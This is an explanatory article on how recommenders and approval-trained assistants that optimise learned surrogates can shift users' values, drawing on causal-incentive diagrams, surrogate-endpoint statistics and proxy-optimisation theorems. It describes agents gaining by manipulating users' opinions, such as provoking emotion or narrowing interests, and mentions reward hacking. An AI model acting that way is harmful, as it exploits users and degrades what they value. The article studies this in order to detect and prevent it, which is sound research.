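# How an AI agent can change a user's values through effects its learned objective does not record

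## What a learned objective records about a user and what it leaves out

Many AI systems that serve individual people, such as news feeds, shopping sites and chatbots, choose their outputs to raise a numerical score. Their designers want the score to track what the user values. They cannot record values directly, so they fit a statistical model to things they can record, such as clicks or star ratings, and have the system try to raise the model's output. This learned stand-in is called a surrogate. A user's values can change, partly because of the system's own choices, and the surrogate may not record the change. The score can then stay high while the user comes to want different things. Researchers developed most of the theory by studying recommender systems, which pick articles, videos or products for a user, but the same problem now applies to assistants that companies train on human approval.

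### How engineers learn a surrogate

*What are you optimizing for?* (2021), a paper built on case studies of recommender systems, describes a common process. A company chooses an outcome it wants and turns it into a concept, such as "satisfaction". It then writes a formula or trains a model to measure the concept, and adjusts its recommendations based on that metric.

On most large platforms the main metric is predicted engagement, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Engagement means anything a user does to an item: a click, a like, a comment, time spent watching. A classifier estimates the probability of each action, and the core of the ranking formula typically adds the estimates up with weights:

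score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

Full formulas often contain hundreds more terms. The basic practice is still in use. For example, X (formerly Twitter) published its feed's code in January 2026, and the marketing trade site PPC Land reports that the feed ranks posts by predicted probabilities of engagement.

Platforms also ask people directly through item surveys. They ask a small random share of users a question such as "is this post worth your time?", and a model then predicts how everyone else would have answered. One platform at the workshop reported a correlation of about 0.2 between such predictions and real answers, so the predictions can be rough. Chatbot developers often have a rater read two answers and pick the better one, then fit a reward model that gives the picked answer the higher number.

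A learned objective describes the user as of some date. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) points out that recommenders work from past behaviour and from ratings of items the user has already experienced. A user's preference state is whatever in them determines how they evaluate outcomes at a given time. A click model fit in March to the previous winter's clicks is at best an estimate of the winter's preference state, which may have changed since. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) notes that preferences shift with context and over time, and that how people are asked affects their answers. For example, they choose differently when the same options are presented as losses instead of gains. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, add that the system itself can change preferences. A program that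 adapts to a user's preferences alters what the user meets every day, which alters their behaviour, and habits of behaviour in turn form preferences.

### What a click or a rating reveals

Behaviour is what a reader does, such as opening an article. A belief is what the reader takes to be true. A preference is a ranking of options, such as this article over that one, and a value is a standard the reader would stand by on reflection, such as being an informed citizen. Some of these can easily change while others stay the same. A reader who comes to believe a storm is coming may open the weather report without caring more about weather than before. Another may prefer gossip at the end of a long day and still value being informed.

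A click log records only what a user does, so anything else about the user, such as satisfaction, has to be inferred. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) criticises standard evaluation for treating behaviour as the ground truth for satisfaction. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) illustrate the gap between behaviour and preference with an imaginary "smart pantry" that watches what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner cannot resist Doritos, so he limits himself by keeping only a few small bags. Because he eats whatever is there, the pantry replaces the small bags with large ones, then stocks more large ones. It learns to predict what he will eat, but its data never included what he would choose on deliberation, which is what Kleinberg and colleagues mean by "preference". More records of his eating would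 only make those predictions more accurate.

Ratings come closer to recording a user's values, since the user at least states an evaluation. But each rating covers only one item and answers only one wording of the question. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" The first question seems closer to measuring preferences, and the second closer to measuring values. People also rarely give anything other than a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) observes that little is known about how users weigh one value against another, so even a survey that asked about values directly would leave much unknown.

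Preferences and values both belong to the preference state, since they determine how a user judges outcomes. Beliefs are a borderline case because a new belief can change which article a reader opens without changing what the reader would want if they knew the facts.

### A news recommender and its diagram

Suppose a reader who follows football, local politics and science uses a news app. Each morning a program picks five articles for the front page, using a click model that engineers fitted once to the reader's past record. The model gives a typical football article a 30 per cent chance of a click, a politics article 20 per cent and a science article 15 per cent. The program ranks articles by these probabilities, so most of the page is football. After some months, the reader cares a great deal about football and hardly at all about science, which nobody at the company wanted. Ashton and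 Franklin cite a psychological effect that makes this change plausible, the mere-exposure effect, by which people come to like what they see often.

A causal influence diagram represents such a situation as a graph, with a decision node for what the agent chooses, a utility node for the score the agent maximises, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow means direct causal influence, so changing the node at its tail can change the node at its head even if all other nodes stay fixed. Arrows into the decision node are information links, which show what information the agent has when it chooses. The arrows may not form a loop, so anything that changes over time needs one node for before and another for after. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) developed the analysis of AI systems with these diagrams, and one of its two main examples is a recommender whose posts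 influence a user's opinions.

For the news app, the decision node is the choice of articles and the utility node is total predicted clicks. The structure nodes are the reader's earlier interests, the click record, and the reader's later interests. Six arrows connect these five nodes.

| Arrow | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| Earlier interests → click record | The reader opened what the reader cared about |
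| Click record → articles | An information link: the program has the record when it chooses |
| Click record → score | Engineers fitted the click model to the record |
| Articles → score | The model assigns each article a probability |
| Earlier interests → later interests | Most interests persist |
| Articles → later interests | Reading changes what the reader cares about |

The diagram has no arrow from the user's later interests to the score, because the click model is already fixed and its predictions for a given page stay the same however those interests change. Everitt and colleagues include that arrow in the diagram of their own recommender, because its utility is the user's real clicks, which depend on the user's opinions after seeing the posts. Which diagram is right depends on how a company computes the score.

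A channel is a causal route from the agent's action to the user's preference state. The app's diagram shows a short one, a single arrow from articles to later interests. Longer channels surely exist, since an article can also change a reader's interests by changing what the reader believes about the town council or what the reader's friends talk about at work. A diagram without a node for the friends omits the channel through them, but that channel still affects the reader's interests. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires somebody to know the causal relationships.

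### Three senses of "unobserved"

People who say that a system's influence on its users goes "unobserved" may mean any of three things, and switching between these meanings within an argument leads to errors.

A variable can be absent from the agent's inputs. In the diagram no arrow runs from it to the decision, and for Everitt and colleagues this alone settles whether a node counts as observed. (The reader's interests change over many days, so the decision that matters here is each following morning's.)

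A variable is absent from the objective if its value makes no difference to the score, given the same articles and the same record. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. The robot will probably knock over a vase in its way, because the vase has no bearing on its reward. A user's preferences may be left out deliberately, because somebody would otherwise have to write down which preferences users ought to have. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls that task unenviable. An unrepresented channel is a channel that passes through a variable missing from the surrogate or from the causal model behind the surrogate.

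A variable can also be missing from the designers' data because nobody at the company records it. The diagram doesn't show this, since its information links run only to the agent. A channel is unmeasured when neither the agent nor the designers collect data on it.

Small changes to the news app separate what affects the program's score, what the company has on file, and what the program receives as input. If the company rewards the program for the reader's real clicks over the coming month, and sends out a quarterly questionnaire about interests that the program never receives, the reader's interests affect the score and are in the company's files but are missing from the program's inputs. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) assumes a similar division of labour, in which the agent's model holds the details of its task, while a person, typically the user, measures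 the side effects and rearranges the surroundings to reduce them.

In another case, the program also receives the questionnaire answers but is again scored with the old click model. The agent and the designers both have the information, but the score does not depend on it. In the remaining case, the program runs on the reader's phone, where it can read a list of favourite topics that the reader keeps up to date. A counter on the phone rewards the program for real clicks. The company receives only the number of daily visits, so the designers alone lack the information.

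The data a platform collects may also fail to show a change in its users. Platforms survey users about their general attitudes and well-being, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experiments for deciding whether to launch a new ranking feature usually last a week or two. They also report that ranking changes typically move these broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations, even after one to six months. Effects that small are undetectable in an ordinary experiment. The workshop's summary warns against treating such null results as proof that platforms have no effect.

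### Why an agent lacks knowledge of its side effects

The news program has no information about the reader's fading interest in science. Such gaps are normal. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, argue that every agent in a complex setting acts on a model that ignores parts of its environment, whether people wrote the model or a machine learned it. This happens because developers overlook details, cannot get accurate information about where the system will run, or come from a different culture than its users and misjudge what those users would mind. All of these could apply to the app. Its team may never have thought about the breadth of a reader's interests, and has no data on what the reader reads elsewhere. If the developers grew up with newspapers that people bought for the sports pages, a front page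 full of football would not seem like a problem to them.

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects partly by whether the agent can observe them fully, partially or not at all. The drift towards football is fully observable if the reader keeps an honest list of interests and the program receives it. It is partially observable if the program has only the reading history inside the app, because a fall in science reading could mean lost interest or a new subscription to a science magazine. A program that receives only the day's articles and a fixed table of click probabilities cannot observe the drift at all. This classification is based on the agent's inputs, so the company or the reader's family may still notice a side effect that the agent cannot observe.

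A record of an effect also doesn't show whether the effect is undesirable. A program could have a complete record of the reader's declining interest in science and still have no information on whether the reader would object. That information has to come from a person, or from a rule that a person wrote.

### Side effect and manipulation

Researchers on automated planning define a side effect broadly. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) defines it as any real-world change that a plan causes and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. The change need not be bad. For example, the app might give a user a lasting interest in cricket. The definition also covers changes that an agent causes in order to score higher, as long as the goal does not mention them. Work on incentives needs a narrower definition that excludes changes that are a means to a higher score.

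A rough test of whether an agent has an incentive to change a user is whether it would have scored worse had the user stayed the same. In the app with the fixed click model, it would not have, because the predicted clicks for a page full of football are equally high whether or not the reader still cares about science. The narrowing of the reader's interests is therefore a side effect. But if the company rewards the program for real clicks over the coming month, a program that plans a month ahead can gain by producing a reader who cares only about football, because such a reader clicks more predictably. Under the formal definition, whether there is an incentive depends on whether a causal path runs from the agent's decision through the user's preferences to the score.

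An agent can influence a user without manipulating them. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, mention a definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence. They suggest that recommenders can meet it, since companies typically train them to influence the user by any means, including appeals to bias and emotion, but they consider it unclear whether current systems are manipulative. A commenter on their post doubted that "covert" can be defined precisely, since almost any article plays on somebody's biases. Farquhar and colleagues define "intentional" without making any claim about what goes on inside the program. They call an influence intentional when the agent has an incentive to exert it and does exert it. They also note that an agent without such an incentive may still affect the user's preferences systematically, as a side effect of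 pursuing something else.

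## When a good score can hide a harmful change in the user

A news app's score can rise while its readers lose interests they used to value. Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem. Counting deaths in a drug trial can take years, so they often substitute a quicker measure, called a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure. Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, recount how the US Food and Drug Administration approved three drugs because they suppressed irregular heartbeats. Later trials showed that the drugs increased mortality, and one estimate puts the excess deaths in the United States at 50,000.

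### A test from clinical trials

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict test of whether a surrogate can stand in for the true outcome. Write T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. In its simplest form, the test is that Y must be independent of T given S:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Among patients with the same surrogate value, those on the new drug must have the same prospects as those on the old one. If this holds, a treatment that has no effect on the surrogate also has no effect on the outcome. Prentice also required that the surrogate help predict the outcome.

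For the news app, T is the policy for filling the front page, S is the total of predicted clicks, and Y is how well the reader fares by the standard the reader held at the start. Prentice wrote about drugs and cancer screening, but some recent work on software also draws on the test. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) applies the idea to online experiments. One example is a streaming service that tests a recommendation algorithm against how many users remain after 90 days. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026), a paper on scoring how AI agents go about a task, cites Prentice alongside work on reward hacking, in which an agent raises its reward in ways its designers did not want. Chen's outcomes are purchases and retention, however, so applying the test to a user's values is a further step.

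Prentice stressed that a surrogate is adequate only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol, which prevent heart disease in a different way. This restriction matters for an agent that searches for high-scoring policies, because engineers may have checked the score against past policies, but the agent can find one that nobody has run.

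### How the surrogate can improve while the outcome gets worse

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the surrogate paradox as a case where, on average, a treatment raises the surrogate and a higher surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three possible causes, taken from work by VanderWeele: the treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, another factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome, or the treatment may change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it.

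A bypassing effect best fits the news app, where articles change a reader's interests but the score does not include those interests. Chen analyses such effects in a linear model. In one setting, the treatment raises the surrogate by 0.3, and each point of surrogate adds 0.5 to the outcome, so the gain through the surrogate is 0.15. The treatment also changes the outcome directly by δ, bypassing the surrogate, so the total effect is 0.15 + δ. An analyst who predicts the outcome from the surrogate will miss over 99 per cent of δ. If δ were −0.4, the analyst would report a gain of about 0.15 instead of the true loss of 0.25.

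The size of the bypassing effect may also depend on the surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* considers a drug with a risk of lethal toxicity. If the risk is unrelated to the surrogate, a larger improvement in the surrogate can still predict longer survival. But if the risk grows in proportion to the benefit, improving the surrogate might not improve survival. The news app could resemble the second case, since each extra football article gets clicks and further narrows the reader's interests.

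A surrogate can look more useful than it is when it and the outcome share a cause. Readers with a free evening open more articles and are also more content, so clicks predict contentment even if reading adds little to it. In Chen's algebraic example, T is the treatment, U is a hidden factor that the treatment does not affect, such as free time, S = T + U is the score, and Y = S + U is the outcome. In records from before the new policy, T is 0, and a reader whose score is one point higher has an outcome two points higher, because the score also reflects free time. The new policy raises both the score and the outcome by one point, so a forecast based on the old records predicts twice the real gain. The forecast can also get the sign wrong, because even if extra reading did slight harm, the heaviest readers in the records could still be the most content.

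Kallus and Mao point out that a hidden common cause of the surrogate and the outcome can break Prentice's condition even in a perfect randomised trial, because researchers can randomise the drug but usually not the surrogate. They conclude that surrogates should supplement the true outcome rather than replace it, and propose measuring the true outcome for at least some people.

An example with invented numbers shows the third source. Suppose a new front page leads 60 of 100 readers to open one more article a day, and each of them loses one point of well-being as a result. The other 40 would each gain four points from an extra article, but the new page does not get them to open one. The page raises reading by an average of 0.6 articles a day, and an extra article would raise well-being by an average of one point across all 100 readers, yet the page lowers average well-being by 0.6 points.

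Passing Prentice's test does not rule out the paradox. According to *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026), which uses a learned model's predictions as the surrogate, ruling it out also requires a guarantee of monotonicity. This means, roughly, that a higher surrogate value always goes with a better outcome.

A good average can also hide harm to many individuals. In *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) constructed a case in which Prentice's condition holds, the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, and a better surrogate worsens nobody's outcome. The average effect on the outcome is a gain of 0.03, yet the treatment harms 23.5 per cent of people. Their medical example is warfarin, which prevents strokes but causes dangerous bleeding in some patients. They prove that this cannot happen if the surrogate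 has only two values and the treatment affects the outcome only through it, but it can happen if the surrogate has three values. An engagement score usually has many more than two values.

### Choosing by the surrogate

A recommender chooses separately for each user, over and over, so its closest medical parallel is a rule that decides from a patient's characteristics who gets a treatment, rather than a drug trial that compares a few treatments. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) shows that a rule built to maximise a surrogate can harm the outcome for everyone, even if surrogate and outcome are highly correlated. If the treatment always moves both in the same direction, the rule that is best for the surrogate is also best for the outcome, as long as there is no limit on how many patients can be treated. With a limit, the rule may still produce worse outcomes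 than picking patients at random, because the patients whose surrogate improves most may be those whose outcome improves least. A recommender faces a similar limit when it fills a front page with five slots.

Maximising a score can select for harm. In an invented example, a news app has two possible policies, and each point of its score is worth one point to the reader, apart from any effect on the reader's interests. Policy A raises the score by 1 and leaves the reader's interests unchanged. Policy B raises it by 1.5 but narrows the reader's interests, which is a loss of 2 points by the original standard. An agent that maximises the score chooses B, even though B leaves the reader 0.5 points worse off by that standard and A would leave them 1 point better off.

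| Policy | Gain in score | Cost of narrower interests | Total for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

An agent that maximises the score chooses B, which leaves the reader worse off than if nothing had changed. Prentice's condition fails here because two readers with the same score would fare differently under the two policies. A more accurate click model would not help, since the score already measures the value of the articles correctly and its only error is leaving out the harm from narrowing. B would be better for the reader only if that harm were less than 0.5, which is B's advantage in score.

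The company might not be able to detect this problem from past data. If it had only run policies like A, the score would match the reader's benefit perfectly in its records. An agent that could only make small adjustments to A would not harm the reader. The harm appears once the agent can search widely enough to find B, so improving the search without improving the score can make the reader worse off.

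### A score that covers only some of what a person values

The two-policy example assumes that the higher-scoring policy does harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask under what conditions optimising an incomplete score must eventually do harm.

In their model, the state of the world has L attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility U rises with each of them. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible, so beyond some point, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The person gives a robot a proxy, a score that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. The robot then changes the world step by step, and the proxy either reaches its maximum or rises without limit. Nothing else in the model restricts how the robot does this.

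Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main illustration is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being extremely hard. In the simulation, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. At the proxy's maximum, revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two attributes are at zero, so total utility is about 14.1. Every other pair of attributes they tried as the proxy also left total utility lower than at the start.

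If an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can lower it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. So if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

That need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem states when the loss has no limit. Pick any level of utility u, however low. Optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring the person's utility down to u or below, provided that two conditions hold:

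- For every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach at least that level is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

To see why, take the state with the highest proxy value among all states with utility of at least u. Compactness guarantees that such a state exists. The robot can still raise the proxy by lowering the omitted attribute further, so the proxy's maximum must lie where utility is below u. Under some further technical assumptions, compactness follows when each attribute adds less utility, relative to the resources it uses, as the person gets more of it.

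It is unclear how far this applies to a user's interests. A reader's interests can narrow only to a single subject, so the loss may be serious but not unlimited. The loss is also limited in the recommender example, where resource use is a sum of squares, so pushing diversity below zero frees no more resources. The model also leaves out hidden attributes that are correlated with recorded ones, because its proxy depends only on the recorded attributes.

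### Limiting the robot's impact and updating its score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. In one, the robot holds every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value. This works if the proxy gives the remaining attributes the same value as the person does, because each gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. But they expect holding the omitted attributes fixed to remain difficult, because the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it.

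The other remedy is for the person to give the robot a new proxy at regular intervals, or to switch it off. Regular updates alone don't guarantee a good result. In the worst case, the robot raises a proxy attribute slightly while greatly reducing an omitted one, and the person's safest choice is to switch it off at once. Updates work better if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as far as needed to raise the proxy. The person should then put in the proxy the J attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, so that near the starting point, any gain in the proxy also raises utility. The person can repeat this as the world changes, as long as the robot moves slowly compared with the updates. In theory, combining updates with a robot that leaves omitted attributes alone leads to the best possible state.

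These guarantees depend on the person in the model seeing the whole state of the world at every update, including the attributes that the proxy leaves out. A company with no data on the breadth of its readers' interests could not choose the right proxy, so updates give no protection against harm through unmeasured effects.

### What remains when preferences change

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot can change everything the person cares about, but the person's utility function stays the same throughout. Some of their results still hold without this assumption.

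The program is still driven towards the minimum even if the reader's preferences change, because the proof uses only the proxy and the constraint. A program that scores higher by replacing science with football will therefore keep doing so. The theorem on unlimited loss also holds if we still judge outcomes by the original utility function.

The loss can disappear when it is measured by the user's new standard. Suppose that users of the recommender stop caring about diversity and community well-being as both decline, and end up valuing only engagement quality and revenue, which stands in for watch time. The final total of about 14.1 is then the highest possible by their new standard, though it is still about 6 points short of the best by their original one. A company that surveyed its users at the end would find them as satisfied as possible.

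Regular updates are therefore less reliable. Suppose a reader cares slightly less about science each month because the front page contains so little of it. At each update, the company correctly finds that science matters less to the reader than before and gives it less weight. Each update is an improvement by the reader's values that month, but the series of updates can still leave the reader worse off by the values they started with. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that the combined remedy reaches the best state depends on utility rising along a single fixed scale, which doesn't exist here. A company that retrains its click model on recent behaviour has a similar problem.

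Holding omitted attributes constant still works if the robot also leaves the user's preferences alone. Otherwise, the proxy keeps measuring utility by a standard the user may no longer hold.

The theorem also does not cover every loss in the news app. It covers losses that free resources for the proxy, such as front-page slots, since a slot used for science cannot be used for football. The reader's interest in science takes up no slot, so its decline does not raise the program's score under the fixed click model. The model does not determine whether such unrewarded influence usually does harm. That depends on a property researchers call stability.

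### Whether anyone would notice

Companies could check a surrogate against the real outcome, but Chen's results suggest that these checks often fail. Chen compared seven methods for estimating long-term effects on eleven kinds of simulated data. One common method, the surrogate index, predicts each user's long-term outcome from early signals and compares the predictions between groups. Chen's check compares the surrogate index's result with an estimate that also uses real outcomes from some of the users.

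One set of simulations had 10,000 users, with real outcomes for a fifth of them. When between 9 and 37 per cent of the treatment's total effect bypassed the surrogate, the index's error margins were badly misleading, but the check detected no violation on most datasets. With 100,000 users, the same thing happened when between 3 and 16 per cent of the effect bypassed the surrogate. A larger sample lets the check detect smaller violations, but it also narrows the error margins, so even smaller violations are enough to make them wrong.

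The same thing happened with real data from a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, where the surrogate index was off by 24.9 per cent. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 7.2 per cent of the time, and the check flagged a problem in just 11 per cent of random splits of the data. The check did detect the violation in a dataset of about 14 million users. Chen recommends relying mainly on a method that uses real outcomes to correct the predictions, and treating the check as a warning, not as proof that the surrogate index is valid.

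*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, testing the worst case that fits the data and the framework's assumptions. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so data alone cannot show whether the people whose surrogate improved are the ones who benefited. A pass means that effects on the surrogate and on the outcome tend to go together in individuals, although it does not by itself rule out the surrogate paradox in averages. A failure means only that the data cannot settle whether the effects go together.

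These methods all need real outcomes from at least some people. A company can easily record a purchase, but it is much harder to measure how well a reader is doing by a standard they held a year ago, because the company would have had to record that standard at the time.

### A checklist of conditions

Readers can check the conditions below for any system that optimises a surrogate. Some let a system score well while harming the user, and others affect the size of the harm or whether anyone finds it. The last column applies them to the news app with its fixed click model.

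| Condition | Supporting result | News app |
|---|---|---|
| The agent affects the user by a route that bypasses the score | Prentice's condition fails; in Chen's linear model, the estimate misses nearly all of the bypassing effect | Yes: articles change interests, which do not enter the score |
| A hidden factor influences both the score and the outcome | Kallus and Mao: Prentice's condition can fail even in a perfect randomised trial | Likely: free time affects both |
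| The score rises most for users who benefit least | *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*: under a budget, the choice can be worse than random | Unknown without outcomes for individual readers |
| The company looks only at averages | Ma and colleagues: an average gain can coexist with harm to 23.5 per cent of people | Depends on how the company reports its results |
| The score omits something that competes for a limited resource | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell: if optimisation settles down, the omitted attribute ends at its minimum | Yes: science competes with football for five slots |
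| The omitted attribute can fall without a tolerable floor | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell: given compactness, the loss has no limit | Doubtful: interests can narrow only so far |
| The user's standard changes along the way | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell: the guarantees for regular updates assume a fixed utility | Plausible: readers may stop missing science |
| Few users supply real outcomes | Chen: damaging violations often escape the check | Yes: the company records clicks only |

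## Scoring an agent by the user's original preferences

The news app gains nothing by changing its reader's interests, but only because its click model happens to be fixed. Some researchers have proposed fixing a recommender's model deliberately, so that the recommender has no reason to influence its users. Such a frozen preference model scores outcomes by the user's preferences as they were before the agent acted. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) proposed one for a recommender that maximises clicks, in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. Armstrong and Gorman objected in *Counterfactual control incentives* that the recommender might influence users exactly as before, and several researchers replied in the comments on their post.

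### When an agent can gain by influencing a variable

An agent might benefit from a change it cannot cause. Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess program that would benefit if its opponent resigned at once but may have no way to bring that about. An older concept, the value of control, covers such cases because it is positive if the agent could score higher by setting a variable at will. An instrumental control incentive also requires that the agent's own decision can affect the variable.

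Everitt and colleagues define this incentive for an agent that makes one decision and maximises its expected utility U. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, there is some alternative decision d such that

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here o is what the agent observes before deciding, and both sides are averages under the optimal policy. X_d is the value X would have had if the agent had chosen d. On the left side, the agent's actual decision stays the same, X is replaced with X_d, and everything that depends on X is recomputed. If the average utility changes, some of the agent's utility depended on how its decision affected X.

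Under the simpler graphical test, a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through X, to the utility. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so the two sides of the formula are always equal. With such a path, the incentive exists for some choice of the numbers behind the diagram, but a particular system might not have it, so the test can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one is present. Everitt and colleagues add that the test does not measure an incentive's strength.

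*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) extends the test to agents that decide repeatedly, such as a news app that makes a new decision every morning. An analyst can check one decision at a time and treat all the others as chance events. If no path runs from that decision through the variable to the utility, the agent has no instrumental control incentive at that decision. Carey also proves that the same test works for a formal definition of intention, under which an agent intends to influence a variable if that influence was the reason its policy was the best one.

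### Predicting clicks from original opinions

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a recommender that chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. The diagram has five nodes: the user's original opinions, a model of those opinions, the posts, the user's influenced opinions, and the clicks. A path runs from the posts (the decision) through the influenced opinions to the clicks (the utility), so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the influenced opinions. For example, it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, so the recommender could get more clicks by showing posts that provoke strong emotions. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but the recommender cannot change them because they come before its decision.

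Removing either arrow would remove the incentive. Carey and colleagues doubt that posts can be prevented from influencing people, so they remove the arrow from influenced opinions to the score. The company rewards the program for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. The posts still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the score. The program can score higher by choosing posts that the original user would have clicked on, so it should still be useful, but it will also keep serving tastes that the user has outgrown.

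Scoring an agent this way works only if the model predicts what the user would do with their original preferences. Everitt and colleagues warn against a model that includes the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the company offered that post alone. In an earlier paper, Carey and colleagues also suggest a model that assumes posts are independent of one another.

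In the later version of the proposal, Carey defines the score as the clicks a user would give after viewing "inert" posts, which do not change preferences. Nobody can observe these clicks directly, because real users click according to their actual preferences. Carey cites work that infers them, under certain assumptions, from gradual shifts in behaviour over long series of interactions. The design is a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that travel along chosen causal paths.

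### Five links about cats or pandas

Koen Holtman, commenting on Armstrong and Gorman's post, gives an example in which the remedy works. A program chooses five posts to show a user one at a time, each with a link to the next at the bottom. A user who does not click the link leaves the site. The user clicks a link to a cat post with probability 0.5 and the first link to a panda post with probability only 0.4, but reading that panda post changes the user's opinion of pandas, and the user then clicks every later panda link.

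The user reaches the second link only by clicking the first, and so on, so the expected number of clicks on five cat posts is

0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

With five panda posts, the user makes all five clicks with probability 0.4 and none otherwise, for an average of 2.0. If the user's opinion of pandas never changed, each panda link would have a 0.4 chance of a click, and the average would be

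0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66

| Posts shown | Expected real clicks | Expected clicks with opinions frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.0 | 0.66 |

A program that maximises real clicks will show pandas. To apply the formal definition, we keep the panda posts but give the user the opinions they would have had after seeing cat posts. Average clicks fall from 2.0 to 0.66, so the program has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. A program with a frozen preference model shows cats instead, because it scores cats at 0.97 and pandas at 0.66. It leaves the user's opinion of pandas alone but loses more than half the clicks. Holtman describes this as a type of myopia, since the program puts less effort into changing opinions than would maximise clicks.

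The result depends on how engineers train the model. Suppose a company once offered 100 users a link to a panda post, and 40 clicked it. The company then offered those 40 users four more panda links, and they clicked them all. Users therefore clicked 200 of the 260 links offered, or 77 per cent. A model that assumes posts are independent and fits one click rate for each topic would learn this rate for pandas. The program would then choose pandas over cats, even though the model is fixed and the diagram has no path from influenced opinions to the score. The click rate already includes the effect of the first panda post.

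Training only on first links gives the correct figure of 40 per cent, but it uses just 100 of the 260 observations. Holtman thinks training on one post per user would work in principle but might make a recommender much worse, because it discards so much data. He adds that posts are not independent in practice, and that it would be very hard to model one person's original opinions accurately from their clicks alone. Companies would have to combine data from many users, many of whom have already seen the recommender's posts, which makes original opinions hard to separate from influenced ones.

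### Influence without an instrumental control incentive

A correctly trained frozen model can still lead a program to change its users. If the user in Holtman's example clicks a first panda link with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, five panda posts have a frozen score of about 1.38, compared with 0.97 for cats, so the program shows pandas. It would show them even if they had no effect on anyone's opinions, but 60 per cent of users come away with a different opinion of pandas. Holtman notes a more extreme case in which every available post changes the user's opinions, so the program will change them whatever it chooses.

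Carey introduced a wider concept, the impact incentive, to cover such predictable side effects as well as deliberate influence. It requires a baseline policy for comparison, a measure of distance δ, and a threshold c greater than zero. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy satisfies

E[δ(X under the optimal policy, X under the baseline policy)] > c

In the changed panda example, suppose the baseline policy shows five cat posts. Let the distance be 1 if the user's opinion of pandas differs between the two policies, and 0 otherwise. The expected distance is then 0.6, so there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 0.6.

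A diagram admits an impact incentive on X if the decision affects both X and the utility, even if X is not on a path to the utility. If the decision did not affect the utility, every policy would be optimal, including the baseline, and the agent would have no incentive to depart from it. A recommender with a frozen preference model has no instrumental control incentive on its user's opinions, but its diagram admits an impact incentive because posts affect both the opinions and the predicted clicks. The diagram of almost any recommender whose posts can influence people also admits one. Carey's example is persuasive videos that users would have preferred to click on even before the videos changed their preferences.

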